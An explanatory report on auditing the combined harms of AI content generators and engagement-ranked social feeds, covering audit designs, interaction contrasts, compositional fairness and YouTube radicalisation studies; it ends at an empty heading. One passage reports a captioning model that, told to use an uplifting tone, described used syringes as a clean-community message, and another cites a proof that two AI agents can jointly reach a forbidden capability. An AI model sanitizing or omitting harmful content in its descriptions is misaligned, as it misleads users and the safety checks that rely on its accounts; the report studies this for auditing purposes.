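# Auditing the harms of a content generator combined with an engagement-ranked feed

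## How generators, recommenders and audits work

A generator is an AI model that produces text, images or video, together with the people or programs that prompt it. A recommender is the system that chooses and orders the items a user sees. Most large social media feeds use engagement ranking, in which the recommender orders items by how it predicts the user will react, for example by watching, liking, sharing or replying. An audit examines such a system for problematic behaviour, usually from outside the company that runs it. A generator and an engagement-ranked feed may together expose people to harm that neither would cause alone, which makes auditing difficult.

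Some feeds now show only AI-generated content. Vibes, which Meta launched in September 2025, is a feed of short videos that "will become more personalized over time", according to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025). Suppose someone opens a new account on such a feed. The first clips show a cat baking bread, a city under the sea and a slender woman stretching at sunrise. The user swipes past the cat after one second but watches the woman for nine. A few clips later, another slender woman weighs out fruit for breakfast, and the user pauses again. By the end of the evening, most of the clips show thin bodies and small meals. No clip recommends a diet or breaks a rule, and a reviewer who saw any one of them would approve it. The user has not liked or followed anything, so the recommender could use only how long the user watched each clip. Audits try to find out how often real feeds behave this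 way.

### How a ranked feed works

The steps are similar across large platforms. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* (updated November 2025) outlines how Instagram recommends reels. The recommender first gathers candidates, such as reels from accounts the user follows and reels that resemble ones the user recently engaged with. A lightweight model cuts these to about 100, and a filter removes reels that may break Instagram's rules or that Instagram will not recommend. Other models predict how the user would react to the remaining reels. The system then scores each reel and shows the highest-scoring first. Facebook's video tab starts from a larger pool. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the first cut leaves about 1,000 videos, and the system scores the top 200.

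The predictions cover acts as small as a pause, which counts as data whether or not the user means anything by it. Instagram's models, for example, estimate how likely a user is to watch less than three seconds of a reel, and how likely they are to watch more of it than 95% of the people who watched reels of that length.

Engineers at LinkedIn give a fuller account of the scoring. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a model that predicts the probability of each of several actions. These include a "long dwell", meaning that the member stays on a post past a set time, and a like, comment or share. The platform then combines the predictions using weights. In the simplest form:

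score = (weight of action 1 × its probability) + (weight of action 2 × its probability) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 0.40 chance of watching video A for a long time and a 0.01 chance of sharing it. For video B, the chances are 0.30 and 0.04. If a long watch has weight 1 and a share has weight 5, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.50, so B comes first. If the platform lowers the weight of a share to 2, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.38, so A comes first, even though the user and the videos are the same. Business rules may then rearrange the list.

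LinkedIn trains its ranking models on logged impressions, each a single appearance of a post on a member's screen, and the actions that followed. It updates the models on new records every day. The newer model that Hertel and colleagues describe also takes in up to 1,000 of the member's most recent impressions and the member's response to each. A pause can therefore affect how the model ranks the next posts for that member and, after retraining, very slightly shift its predictions for other people. Posts that the recommender never shows are not logged as impressions, so the log only covers reactions to what earlier rankings selected.

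New items have no record of reactions, so one way to rank them is to analyse their content. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), executives told investors that a large language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram to identify qualities such as topic and tone, and that ranking systems can use the results. The feed can then show a new clip of a woman weighing fruit to someone likely to be interested before anyone else has watched it.

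### How generated items enter the feed

Users can upload generated items just as they upload any other item. 404 Media reported in *Zuckerberg* that people trying to make money on Facebook post AI-generated material, and that Meta's recommender shows it to users who do not follow the posters. The uploader may have used any company's generator. The uploader has also done some selecting before the recommender begins, and an auditor sees the finished item but not the prompt or the discarded outputs.

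Platforms can also build the generator into the app. On Vibes, Meta accepts only AI-generated videos, makes every post public and lets other users remix it. A remix is both a reaction to one video and a new candidate for the feed, so popular videos tend to lead to new ones derived from them. OpenAI's Sora app, which the company withdrew in April 2026, worked the same way. *The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that because every post came from Sora's own generator, OpenAI could block a video at creation and then filter the feed separately. *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Pocket, a Meta app where people use AI to make small games and browse a social feed of games by others.

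A platform might also generate an item for a single viewer, which Meta has said it plans to do. On the July 2026 call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected Meta's image and video models to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to two existing sets of content, one from friends and followed accounts and one from creators the user does not follow. For such an item, gathering candidates and generating content would be a single step. The item would have no earlier viewers and perhaps no later ones, and an auditor's account might never receive what the real user saw.

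### How companies and researchers test each part

A component test covers the generator alone or the recommender alone. To test a generator, testers write a set of prompts, some ordinary and some designed to bypass the safeguards. An automated classifier or human reviewers then grade each output against a written policy. The usual result is a rate, such as the share of outputs that break the policy. The policy can be detailed. OpenAI's grounds for removing a post from the Sora feed included graphic violence, extremist propaganda, unhealthy dieting, appearance-based comparisons and low-quality engagement bait. But the grader still judges one item at a time, and the rate depends on which prompts the testers chose.

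Outsiders usually have to test a recommender as a black box, supplying inputs and recording what comes back. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed an early taxonomy of five designs for auditing internet platforms: reading the code, collecting information from users about their normal activity, scraping pages with automated requests, running fake accounts, and hiring people as testers. It took the word "audit" from field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers might send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) later sorted published audits into much the same categories. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) adds designs that alter what users see and others that need the platform's help.

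Reading the code has limits, although it sounds like the most direct of these methods. Sandvig and colleagues argued that nobody can interpret a large ranking system by reading its code alone, because its behaviour depends on the data it processes. In January 2026, X published code for a feed that mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from elsewhere and ranks them by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that this would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's AI model Grok in the ranking remained unclear. Harpenau and colleagues also think engineers are unlikely to write misconduct into the code explicitly, and that it more likely emerges when the system runs. For example, a ranker could learn from viewing logs to favour thin bodies without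 containing any line of code about them.

### Control and realism in observing a recommender

Most audits therefore observe the recommender in operation. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, note that studies with real users capture realistic behaviour but are costly and hard to control, while studies with artificial accounts are easier to scale and control but less realistic.

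**Sock puppets** give outsiders the most control they can have on a live platform. A sock puppet is an account that researchers run as if it belonged to an ordinary user, recording what it receives. They give it a persona, which is a fixed description of traits such as age, interests and politics, and a behaviour rule for what it watches, likes, follows or skips. One rule might be to watch every food video to the end and leave all others after two seconds. If two groups of accounts differ only in this rule, a consistent difference in their feeds reflects the recommender's response to it.

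Auditors who change two things at once may not be able to tell which one caused a difference in the results. If accounts with a declared age of 25 follow one behaviour rule and those with a declared age of 55 follow another, the comparison mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. Morosini and colleagues keep the behaviour fixed and vary only what the platform can see.

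AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) explains that nobody can run exactly the same recommender experiment twice, because the output depends on past activity and on other people's reactions. The available items also change quickly. Meta told investors in July 2026 that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's main feed was less than a day old. In a sound design, auditors run the comparison accounts at the same time, with several copies of each.

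The main weakness of scripted test accounts is that they don't get bored or change their minds as people do. Audits of YouTube with test accounts have reached opposite conclusions. Bots are also much easier to build for a browser than for a phone app, as AlgorithmWatch notes, although most people use the app. Platforms may demand a phone number for each account or block accounts that look automated.

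In **data donation**, people give researchers the records of what a platform showed them. Data protection law has made this easier in the European Union since 2018, as most online services now let users download their personal data. These records are more reliable than memory; Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports were wrong up to half the time. But researchers don't assign the donors' traits or behaviour, so causes are hard to separate. If teenage donors see more dieting clips than adults do, the reason could be their age, their tastes, their friends or the recommender. Donors also choose to take part, and people may be least willing to share records on sensitive subjects such as health.

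**Browser experiments** give researchers back some control over what users see. Consenting users install an extension that reorders, hides or adds posts on the page before they see it. The researchers randomly assign people to different versions and compare their behavior or survey answers. Random assignment supports a causal claim about how the altered feed affects real people using real accounts. However, the extension can only rearrange or hide what the platform has already sent, or add items that the researchers supply, so it cannot show what the platform would have gathered under a different ranking rule. One researcher told AlgorithmWatch that browser plug-ins make selection bias worse because only people keen on auditing agree to install them.

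**Experiments run by the platform** avoid most of these compromises. The company assigns a random share of its users to a different feed, such as one in chronological order, and uses it as the baseline for measuring the effect of ranking. Twitter published such an experiment, with several million users, in 2021. Morosini and colleagues regard these experiments as the strongest basis for causal claims, but such experiments are rare and the platform decides whether they happen. AlgorithmWatch adds that few platforms have the credibility for outsiders to take their results seriously. Training one model on the reactions of both groups can also skew the results, because the behaviour of one group can then affect the feed of the other.

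In a **simulation**, researchers build an artificial platform, fill it with synthetic users, and choose the ranking rule and the supply of content themselves. They can remove the generator, rerun the same week from the same starting point and see what changes, which nobody can do on a live platform such as Instagram. The results are only as reliable as the synthetic users are realistic. Researchers can now use language models to simulate users, but Morosini and colleagues point to a growing literature on how far such experiments depart from real behaviour.

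### Why separate tests can miss a joint effect

A generator that passes its test and a recommender that passes an audit on human-made videos could still together produce the evening of thin bodies and small meals. The generator's graders score each clip once, in isolation, while a feed may show the same clip to a million people, or show one person forty clips like it. The recommender's auditors test it with the videos that exist at the time. If people have uploaded only a handful on some narrow theme, the feed soon runs out. A generator can keep supplying more, and whoever prompts it can see which clips held viewers and make more like them. Any resulting harm beyond the sum of the two components' separate effects comes from the combination, and neither component's test would detect it. Sandvig and colleagues described an early form of the problem in 2014, when they attributed some bad behaviour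 to "a combination of an algorithm and its data". One of their examples was YouTube's "reply girls" of 2012, who posted videos with their cleavage in the thumbnail and marked them as responses to popular topical videos, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend them next. If enough uploaders did this, they reasoned, the site would recommend pictures of breasts to people interested in politics, although nobody had designed it to. They added that no one had studied whether this had happened.

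## When a harm belongs to the combination and not to a part

To work out how much harm a generator and a ranked feed cause together, an auditor needs to know what each does without the other. That means measuring harm under four conditions. The content is either human-made or generated, and the feed uses either a baseline order, such as newest first, or engagement ranking. Suppose an auditor counts the harmful items among every 1,000 that users see, with these invented results:

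| | Baseline feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made content | 2 | 4 |
| Generated content | 3 | 15 |

On the baseline feed, generated content adds one harmful item. With human-made content, engagement ranking adds two. If these effects simply added up, a feed with both would contain 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 harmful items per 1,000. It contains 15, so the other 10 come from the combination. The interaction contrast gives the same answer in one step. It is the rate with both components, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither:

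15 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 10

The 2 goes back in because the 3 and the 4 both include it, so subtracting them removes it twice.

An auditor who skips the baseline feed can easily blame the generator for harm that comes from the combination. On the ranked feed, harm rises from 4 to 15 when generated content replaces human-made content, so the generator seems to add 11 harmful items. On the baseline feed, it adds one. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (2024) defines the contrast as the gap between two such differences, here 11 − 1. The contrast can also be negative. It would be −1 if the ranked feed with generated content contained only 4 harmful items, which might happen if viewers skipped generated clips and the recommender learned to show them less often.

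Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases with two causes. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, apply it to lung cancer. In their data, the risk per 1,000 people was 1.1 for those who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 6.7 for those exposed only to asbestos, 9.5 for those who only smoked and 45.0 for those with both exposures. The contrast is 29.9, so about two-thirds of the risk among people with both exposures comes from the combination, provided that the four groups don't differ in other ways that affect risk. Audits of feeds have to meet the same condition.

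### Adding or multiplying

Whether two causes interact can depend on whether their effects are compared by adding or multiplying. Suppose the harm rate is 2 with neither cause, 3 with generated content alone, 4 with ranking alone, and 6 with both. The contrast is 6 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so there is an interaction on the additive scale. There is none on the multiplicative scale, because generated content alone multiplies the harm by 1.5, ranking alone multiplies it by 2, and the two together multiply it by 3, which is 1.5 × 2. In the first example there is an interaction on both scales, because the combined rate of 15 is 7.5 times the baseline of 2.

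The additive scale suits a count of people harmed. VanderWeele and Knol explain why with a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, so a doctor comparing ratios would have no reason to prefer either group. But 100 doses cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. Similarly, if the rates of 2, 3, 4 and 6 are people harmed per 1,000 users, moving 1,000 users from the ranked feed to the baseline feed halves the number harmed for both kinds of content, from 4 to 2 if it is human-made and from 6 to 3 if it is generated. A regulator who could change the feed for only one kind of content should therefore start with generated content, where the change spares three people instead of two.

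Ratios can even be misleading about whom to help first. In the lung cancer data, the combined risk ratio is slightly lower than the product of the two separate ratios, which makes asbestos look like a smaller problem for smokers than for non-smokers. Yet VanderWeele and Knol note that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. They recommend reporting both the additive and multiplicative scales, but cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which only one reported an additive measure. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) describe a long debate over the two scales and find that recent work favours the additive one, partly because it shows how much disease could be prevented.

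A count of harmful items doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because ten extra items might reach ten people once each or one person ten times. To make a claim about people, an auditor has to count people under all four conditions.

### Staying under a limit

Companies and regulators often think in terms of limits, so a stricter test requires both a positive contrast and that each component alone stays under an agreed limit while the pair exceeds it. The first example meets this test if the limit is 5 harmful items per 1,000. Generated content on a baseline feed gives 3 and human-made content on a ranked feed gives 4, but generated content on a ranked feed gives 15.

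A pair can exceed the limit even when its components don't interact, so the contrast is needed too. If the rates were 2, 4, 4 and 6, each component would pass and the pair would fail, but the contrast would be zero because the combined increase would equal the sum of the separate increases.

Toxicologists have seen small exposures add up in this way. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, exposed male minnows to five chemicals that mimic or act as oestrogen, and measured a yolk protein that females normally produce. They gave each chemical at one-fifth of the concentration that would produce half the maximum response, so the five together made up one full dose. No chemical had a statistically significant effect alone, but the mixture had about the effect predicted by adding up the doses. *Synergistic Disruption of External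 Male Sex Organ Development by a Mixture* (2009) found that four chemicals had effects in combination at doses that regulators would treat as having no effect individually. It also detected synergism, meaning a larger effect than adding up the doses would predict.

Whether a system passes also depends on the limit chosen. At a limit of 3.5, ranking alone would fail in the first example, and at 20 even the combination would pass. An auditor should therefore agree on the limit before seeing the results.

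### Selection, adaptation and accumulation

A generator and a recommender can produce joint harm by at least three routes, which call for different measurements.

Selection occurs when the feed's ranking favours rare harmful items in the generator's output. Suppose 0.1% of the output is harmful, and the recommender is 20 times likelier to show a harmful item than a harmless one. Among 1,000 available items, one has a weight of 20 and 999 have a weight of 1. The harmful share of what users see is then 20 ÷ 1,019, or about 2%, although a test of the generator alone would correctly measure 0.1%.

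A ranker could acquire such a preference just by predicting engagement. In a 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Mark Zuckerberg discussed "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking Facebook's rules. According to Search Engine Journal, he said users engage more with it than with other content, even when they say they don't like it.

Selection produces a positive contrast only if the generator raises the share of harmful content available to the ranker. If 0.1% of human-made content were harmful too, and the ranker favoured it just as strongly, the ranked feed would reach 2% without any generator and the contrast would be zero. If only 0.02% of human-made content is harmful, the rates per 1,000 are about 0.2 with neither component, 1 with the generator alone, 4 with ranking alone and 20 with both, which gives a contrast of about 15. The generator multiplies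 the supply of harmful items by 5 and the ranker multiplies their exposure by about 20, so there is almost no interaction on the multiplicative scale, and an auditor who reported only ratios would miss the joint effect.

Adaptation occurs when the generator or the people using it learn what the feed rewards. For example, uploaders may make more of the clips that held viewers. If this raises the harmful share of the output from 0.1% to 0.5% and the ranker's preference stays the same, the harmful share of what users see rises from about 2% to about 9%. The model has not changed, so a test with last month's prompts would still give 0.1%. In his note, Zuckerberg also treated distribution as an incentive. He proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people so that human creators would have less reason to make them.

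Auditors who show one fixed collection of generated clips on both feeds can measure selection but not adaptation. To include adaptation, they have to let creators respond to each feed for a while and then measure what the creators produce. Laboratory experiments that do this come later in the report.

Harm can also come from accumulation, when items that are harmless on their own do harm through repetition. In *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube*, Beser and Graham (2025) describe categories of video that are "innocuous in a single view" but could be a problem for some teenagers who watch them repeatedly. YouTube therefore leaves these videos up but spreads out how often it recommends them to teenagers. It began with videos that compare idealised bodies and videos of intimidation or fights without contact, and later added other categories, including get-rich-quick schemes. Beser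 and Graham do not say how many views it takes for repetition to become a problem.

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* also covers this kind of harm. It defines harm as physical or psychological, and includes harm from the way a service disseminates content as well as from the content itself. It also includes "cumulative harm", which occurs when someone repeatedly encounters one kind of content, or encounters it in combination with another kind, including as a result of a service's algorithms. A feed that alternated between dieting advice and pictures of thin bodies could fall under this definition, which sets no minimum number of posts, even if each post were acceptable.

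Two feeds can show the same proportion of clips on a topic but expose individual users to very different amounts of it. Suppose 10% of the clips shown on each feed are about dieting, and each feed has 100 users who watch 100 clips each. On one feed, every user sees 10 dieting clips. On the other, 10 users see only dieting clips and the other 90 see none. An auditor who counts clips will find no difference, so the auditor has to count people or sessions, such as the number of users who see more than 30 dieting clips in an evening.

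The choice of unit can also change the contrast. Suppose a user sees 10 dieting clips in an evening with neither component, 25 with either one alone and 40 with both. The contrast in clips is 40 − 25 − 25 + 10 = 0. But if most people can watch 30 clips without harm and can't watch 40, almost all of the harm appears only when both components are present, so the contrast in people harmed is large.

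### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove a similar result about the fairness of algorithms in *Fairness Under Composition*. They call an algorithm fair if people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. They consider a website where two advertisers, one offering jobs and the other selling household goods, compete for a single advert space.

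Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them half of the time. Ana is much likelier to buy household goods, so a household goods advertiser bids for her 80% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time. Each advertiser is fair for its own task. But if the household goods advert wins whenever both advertisers bid, Ana and Ben see the job advert only when the household goods advertiser doesn't bid. Ana's chance of seeing it is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

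Dwork and Ilvento proved that this problem can arise for any two tasks on which people differ, whatever rule settles the ties. As a remedy, they propose that the website pick one advertiser at random before anyone bids, and let only that advertiser decide. Ana and Ben then have the same chance of seeing the job advert, though the site shows fewer adverts overall. Careful combination can also make a fair system out of parts that seem unfair. Tests of the parts alone therefore can't show whether the whole is fair.

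Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, extended this to recommenders, which often multiply scores from several models. In their example, one book by a non-white author has a predicted click rate of 0.1 and a predicted rating of 0.4, and another has a click rate of 0.4 and a rating of 0.1. Two books by white authors have click rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and ratings of 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Ranking by either score alone puts the books by non-white authors first and last. Multiplying the scores gives 0.04 for both of those books and 0.06 for both books by white authors, which therefore take the top two places.

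The problem was smaller in practice than the example suggests. Wang and colleagues at Google tested several datasets, including one from a large recommender in use. They found that making each model fair separately removed most of the unfairness in the final ranking, although fixing only one model was not enough. Joint effects are possible in principle, but an auditor still has to measure them in each system.

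Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two AI agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. In the simplest case, the capability has two prerequisites and each agent holds one. If reaching the capability counts as 1 and not reaching it as 0, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so all of the harm belongs to the combination. Feeds are rarely this clear-cut, because a generator and a recommender can each do some harm alone.

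Safety engineers have come to a similar view by studying accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents can happen when no component has failed, and that good benchmark results are necessary but do not establish that a system is safe. In one of its cases, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 had already worked well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Similarly, if a recommender passes an audit on human-made videos, that is weak evidence about how it will handle generated ones.

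### Generative models inside the recommender

Platforms also use generative models within the recommender itself, for example to caption images or expand a search query. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, list the harms that this can cause. The researchers work at Pinterest, and their taxonomy does not cover AI-made posts in a feed. Its main categories are:

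| Harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system demeans a group or gets a user's identity wrong | A search for bi pride outfits returns gay pride shirts |
| Quality of service | The system ignores a detail that the user included on purpose | A search for outfits for women over 50 leads to suggestions that ignore age |
| Sanitization | The model describes harmful material in positive terms | A photo of used syringes gets a cheerful caption |
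| Hallucination | The model adds claims that the input does not support | A description invents a fact about a product's safety |
| Superfluous pro-social language | The model stresses a group trait that is beside the point | A caption praises the "diverse" skin tones of one group of women but not another |

Sanitization is the clearest example of a joint failure. Herlihy and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to caption a photo of used syringes, and it described discarded bottles, syringes and trash. They then added an instruction that a well-meaning designer might write, to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible. The new caption for the same photo was an appeal to "keep our communities clean and green" and left out the syringes.

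A safety check that reads only the caption would pass a caption that sanitizes a harmful image, so the check has to compare the two. If a recommender relied on such captions to decide which posts to hold back, it might, for example, show users a post that promotes self-harm because a model had described the post as a story of hope. Herlihy and colleagues give examples from a few older models and do not estimate how often sanitization happens on a real platform.

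### Is every harm on a feed joint?

The interaction contrast compares generated content with human-made content, and a ranked feed with a baseline feed. If the harm rate is 2 with human-made content on the baseline feed, 4 with either change alone, and 6 with both, then both components cause harm and none of it belongs to the combination. Every harm would count as joint if the comparison were instead with no content or no feed at all, because someone has to make an item and something has to show it.

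The objection does apply to anyone who reports only that an interaction exists. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two causes that both have an effect must interact on at least one of the two scales, so finding an interaction on some scale shows little more than that both causes matter. An auditor needs to choose the scale in advance and report the size of the contrast. In the first example, 10 of the 15 harmful items belong to the combination, 2 to ranking, 1 to the generator and 2 to the background.

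This division depends on the baseline. If the auditor had picked a baseline feed on which generated content gave 10 harmful items per 1,000 instead of 3, with the other rates unchanged, the contrast would have been 15 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 3. Auditors should name the baseline whenever they report a contrast.

The contrast also doesn't settle who is to blame. In the first example, replacing the generated content would remove 11 harmful items, and replacing the ranking would remove 12. These add up to 23, more than the 15 on the feed, because both counts include the same 10 joint items. The generator's maker and the platform could each prevent most of the harm, and each could blame the other.

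### Does "harmless alone" mean "tested too little"?

A second objection is that a component only looks harmless because nobody has tested it enough. If 0.1% of a generator's output is harmful, a test of 1,000 random outputs has a 37% chance of finding nothing. *The Dose Makes the Poison* (2026) warns of the same mistake in toxicology, where people often take a "no observed effect" level to mean that a chemical has no effect. In the fish experiment, chemicals with no detectable effect alone still contributed to the mixture's effect.

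This is a good reason to avoid the word "harmless". It also makes the stricter test harder to pass, because the auditor must show that each component is under the limit, and failing to find harm does not show that. Even 600 outputs with no harmful ones are only just enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate above 5 per 1,000.

Testing each component further would not find the joint harm, because neither test puts generated items through the ranker. When creators adapt to the feed, the prompts that cause the harm don't exist until creators have seen what the feed rewards.

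## YouTube test accounts that reached opposite conclusions

Researchers have long disputed whether YouTube's recommender leads people to extreme political videos, and they have relied heavily on test accounts to study it. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) found that accounts that kept following YouTube's suggestions received a growing share of videos from conspiratorial and extremist channels. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) found that relying on the recommender made viewing more moderate. Both teams gave automated accounts a watch history and then recorded what YouTube recommended. The teams differed in how the accounts behaved once they had that history, and in what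 they compared the accounts with.

The dispute grew out of a fear of "rabbit holes", in which each recommended video is a little more extreme than the last. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said this halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation that it had recommended, according to *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022). The main studies in the dispute collected their data after the change, so they can't show whether the early fears were justified. Earlier audits had a different weakness in that they mostly ignored personalisation, as Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) found in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*.

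YouTube recommends videos on its homepage and in a sidebar beside the video that is playing. It labels the top video in the sidebar "up next" and plays it automatically if the user leaves autoplay on.

### Accounts that always follow the next suggestion

Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 random videos that matched its group's leaning, for 30 seconds each. The puppets did not log in, because YouTube requires a phone number for each account, but browser cookies let YouTube link each puppet's views.

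To score a video, the researchers found Twitter users who had shared it and counted the well-known figures on the left (L) and right (R) whom those users followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the sharers followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant would be 20 ÷ 40 = +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and videos at +0.6 or above count as very right.

The puppets' homepages largely matched their watch histories. The first recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for the very-right puppets and very left 58% of the time for the very-left ones. Among the first eight recommendations, the shares were 48% and 33.6%, respectively.

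Each puppet then opened a random video from the training set and followed the up-next recommendations for 20 steps. For the very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos was 37% higher at the end than at the start. There was no such growth in very-left videos for the very-left puppets. The videos hardly became more extreme. Their average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched, and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left videos that very-left puppets watched.

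The more worrying result came from lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put into categories such as "Alt-right", "Conspiracy" and "QAnon". These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, although Haroon and colleagues had not used them in training. Those shares are low, but each puppet collected about 80 recommendations along its trail, and 36.1% of puppets received at least one from these channels. The figure was 40% for very-right puppets and 32% for those in the centre. The share of recommendations fell after the tenth step, which the researchers think happened because the lists covered fewer of the channels deeper in the trail.

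Haroon and colleagues concede that they have no data on what real users click, and that their audit shows what would happen if users always followed the recommendations. A critic whom Iyer quotes in *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* made the same objection and added that the accounts' watch histories did not come from real users.

### Bots that first copy a real person

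Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to meet both objections. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, including 93 from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same data on all four.

One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three ignored the person's later choices. One always took the up-next video, another picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers call these "counterfactual bots" because they show what the same account would have watched if its owner had left every choice to the recommender. They repeated the procedure two or three times for most histories, since YouTube does not give identical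 accounts the same recommendations.

A subtraction then separates the person's preference from the algorithm:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

Suppose that a person's next 60 videos have an average score of 0.18, where 0 is neutral and anything above 0.16 is far right. If the up-next bot's videos average 0.10, the preference is the difference, 0.08, meaning that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have chosen. An auditor with only the bot would see that 0.10 is well to the right of neutral and might blame the recommender. If the bot's videos had averaged 0.22 instead, the preference would be −0.04, meaning that the recommender would have chosen videos further to the right than the person did.

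The measured differences were mostly positive, small for centrists and larger for people with more far-right content in their history. A regression of the gap on the mix of the first 60 videos has a constant of 0.029 for the up-next bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot. For the up-next bot, each far-right video in the history adds about 0.003 to the gap and each centrist video subtracts about 0.001. Someone who had watched 40 far-right videos and 20 centrist ones would have a predicted gap of roughly 0.029 + 0.12 − 0.02, or 0.13. That is large compared with the standard deviation of scores across videos, which is 0.08. But the regression explains only about 6% of the variation in the gap, so it poorly predicts the gap for any single video.

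The gap stayed about the same over the 60 steps. In other experiments, the team found similar results for far-left viewers, and for far-right viewers whose bots also subscribed to their favourite channels.

The team also measured how fast the recommender responds when a person's tastes change. Bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing habits. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

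In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi calls the gap an "intrinsic preference". The subtraction can't establish that, because the person's viewing record includes videos they reached through recommendations, so the control bot does not show what they would have watched on a YouTube without a recommender. If years of recommendations had helped to form a taste for far-right videos, the subtraction would count that taste as the person's own. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these people's viewing would have been less partisan if they had let the recommender make every choice from that day on.

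Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. Their results apply only to YouTube after 2019, and the viewing records come only from desktop computers. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers assigned each video its channel's score and dropped the 20% of videos that had no score.

### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation for why audits with bots and studies of real viewers disagree. The three researchers, two of whom also worked on the counterfactual bots, asked why, if the recommender favours extreme content, it does not drive people to watch it.

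Researchers built a small simulated platform with 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much that user values it. Centrist items have some value for many users, and far-right items have a high value for only a few. The recommender finds the ten users whose records most resemble a given user's and suggests items those ten have consumed.

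In the first simulation, users picked at random from the 20 items on offer, much as a sock puppet follows up-next videos regardless of their content. Wherever they started, they saw more and more items from the two extremes. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step, close to the 12.5% share in the catalogue, to about 17% at the twentieth. A random click on a niche item makes the account resemble the few users who like that niche, and the recommender then draws more suggestions from their records.

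In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick items they valued. Users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose far-right or far-left items. The researchers compared what each user consumed with what that user would have picked from the whole catalogue based on preference alone. For example, if far-right items would have made up 25% of those picks but made up 20% of what the user consumed, the recommender reduced that user's exposure to them. By this measure, the recommender did not amplify either extreme for users from any starting point.

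The drift therefore came from the behaviour rule. It had nothing to do with politics, since the model includes only who likes an item, not how extreme it is. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that an audit with blind clicking could find the same drift towards harmless niche videos, such as ones about Japanese carpentry.

They present the model as something like an existence proof, showing that a simple recommender can produce both sets of findings. They did not test many settings or try to match YouTube. Users in the model have fixed tastes, and nobody makes new items in response to what people watch, so it can't show what happens when a recommender changes people's preferences or when creators adapt to it.

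### What real viewers clicked

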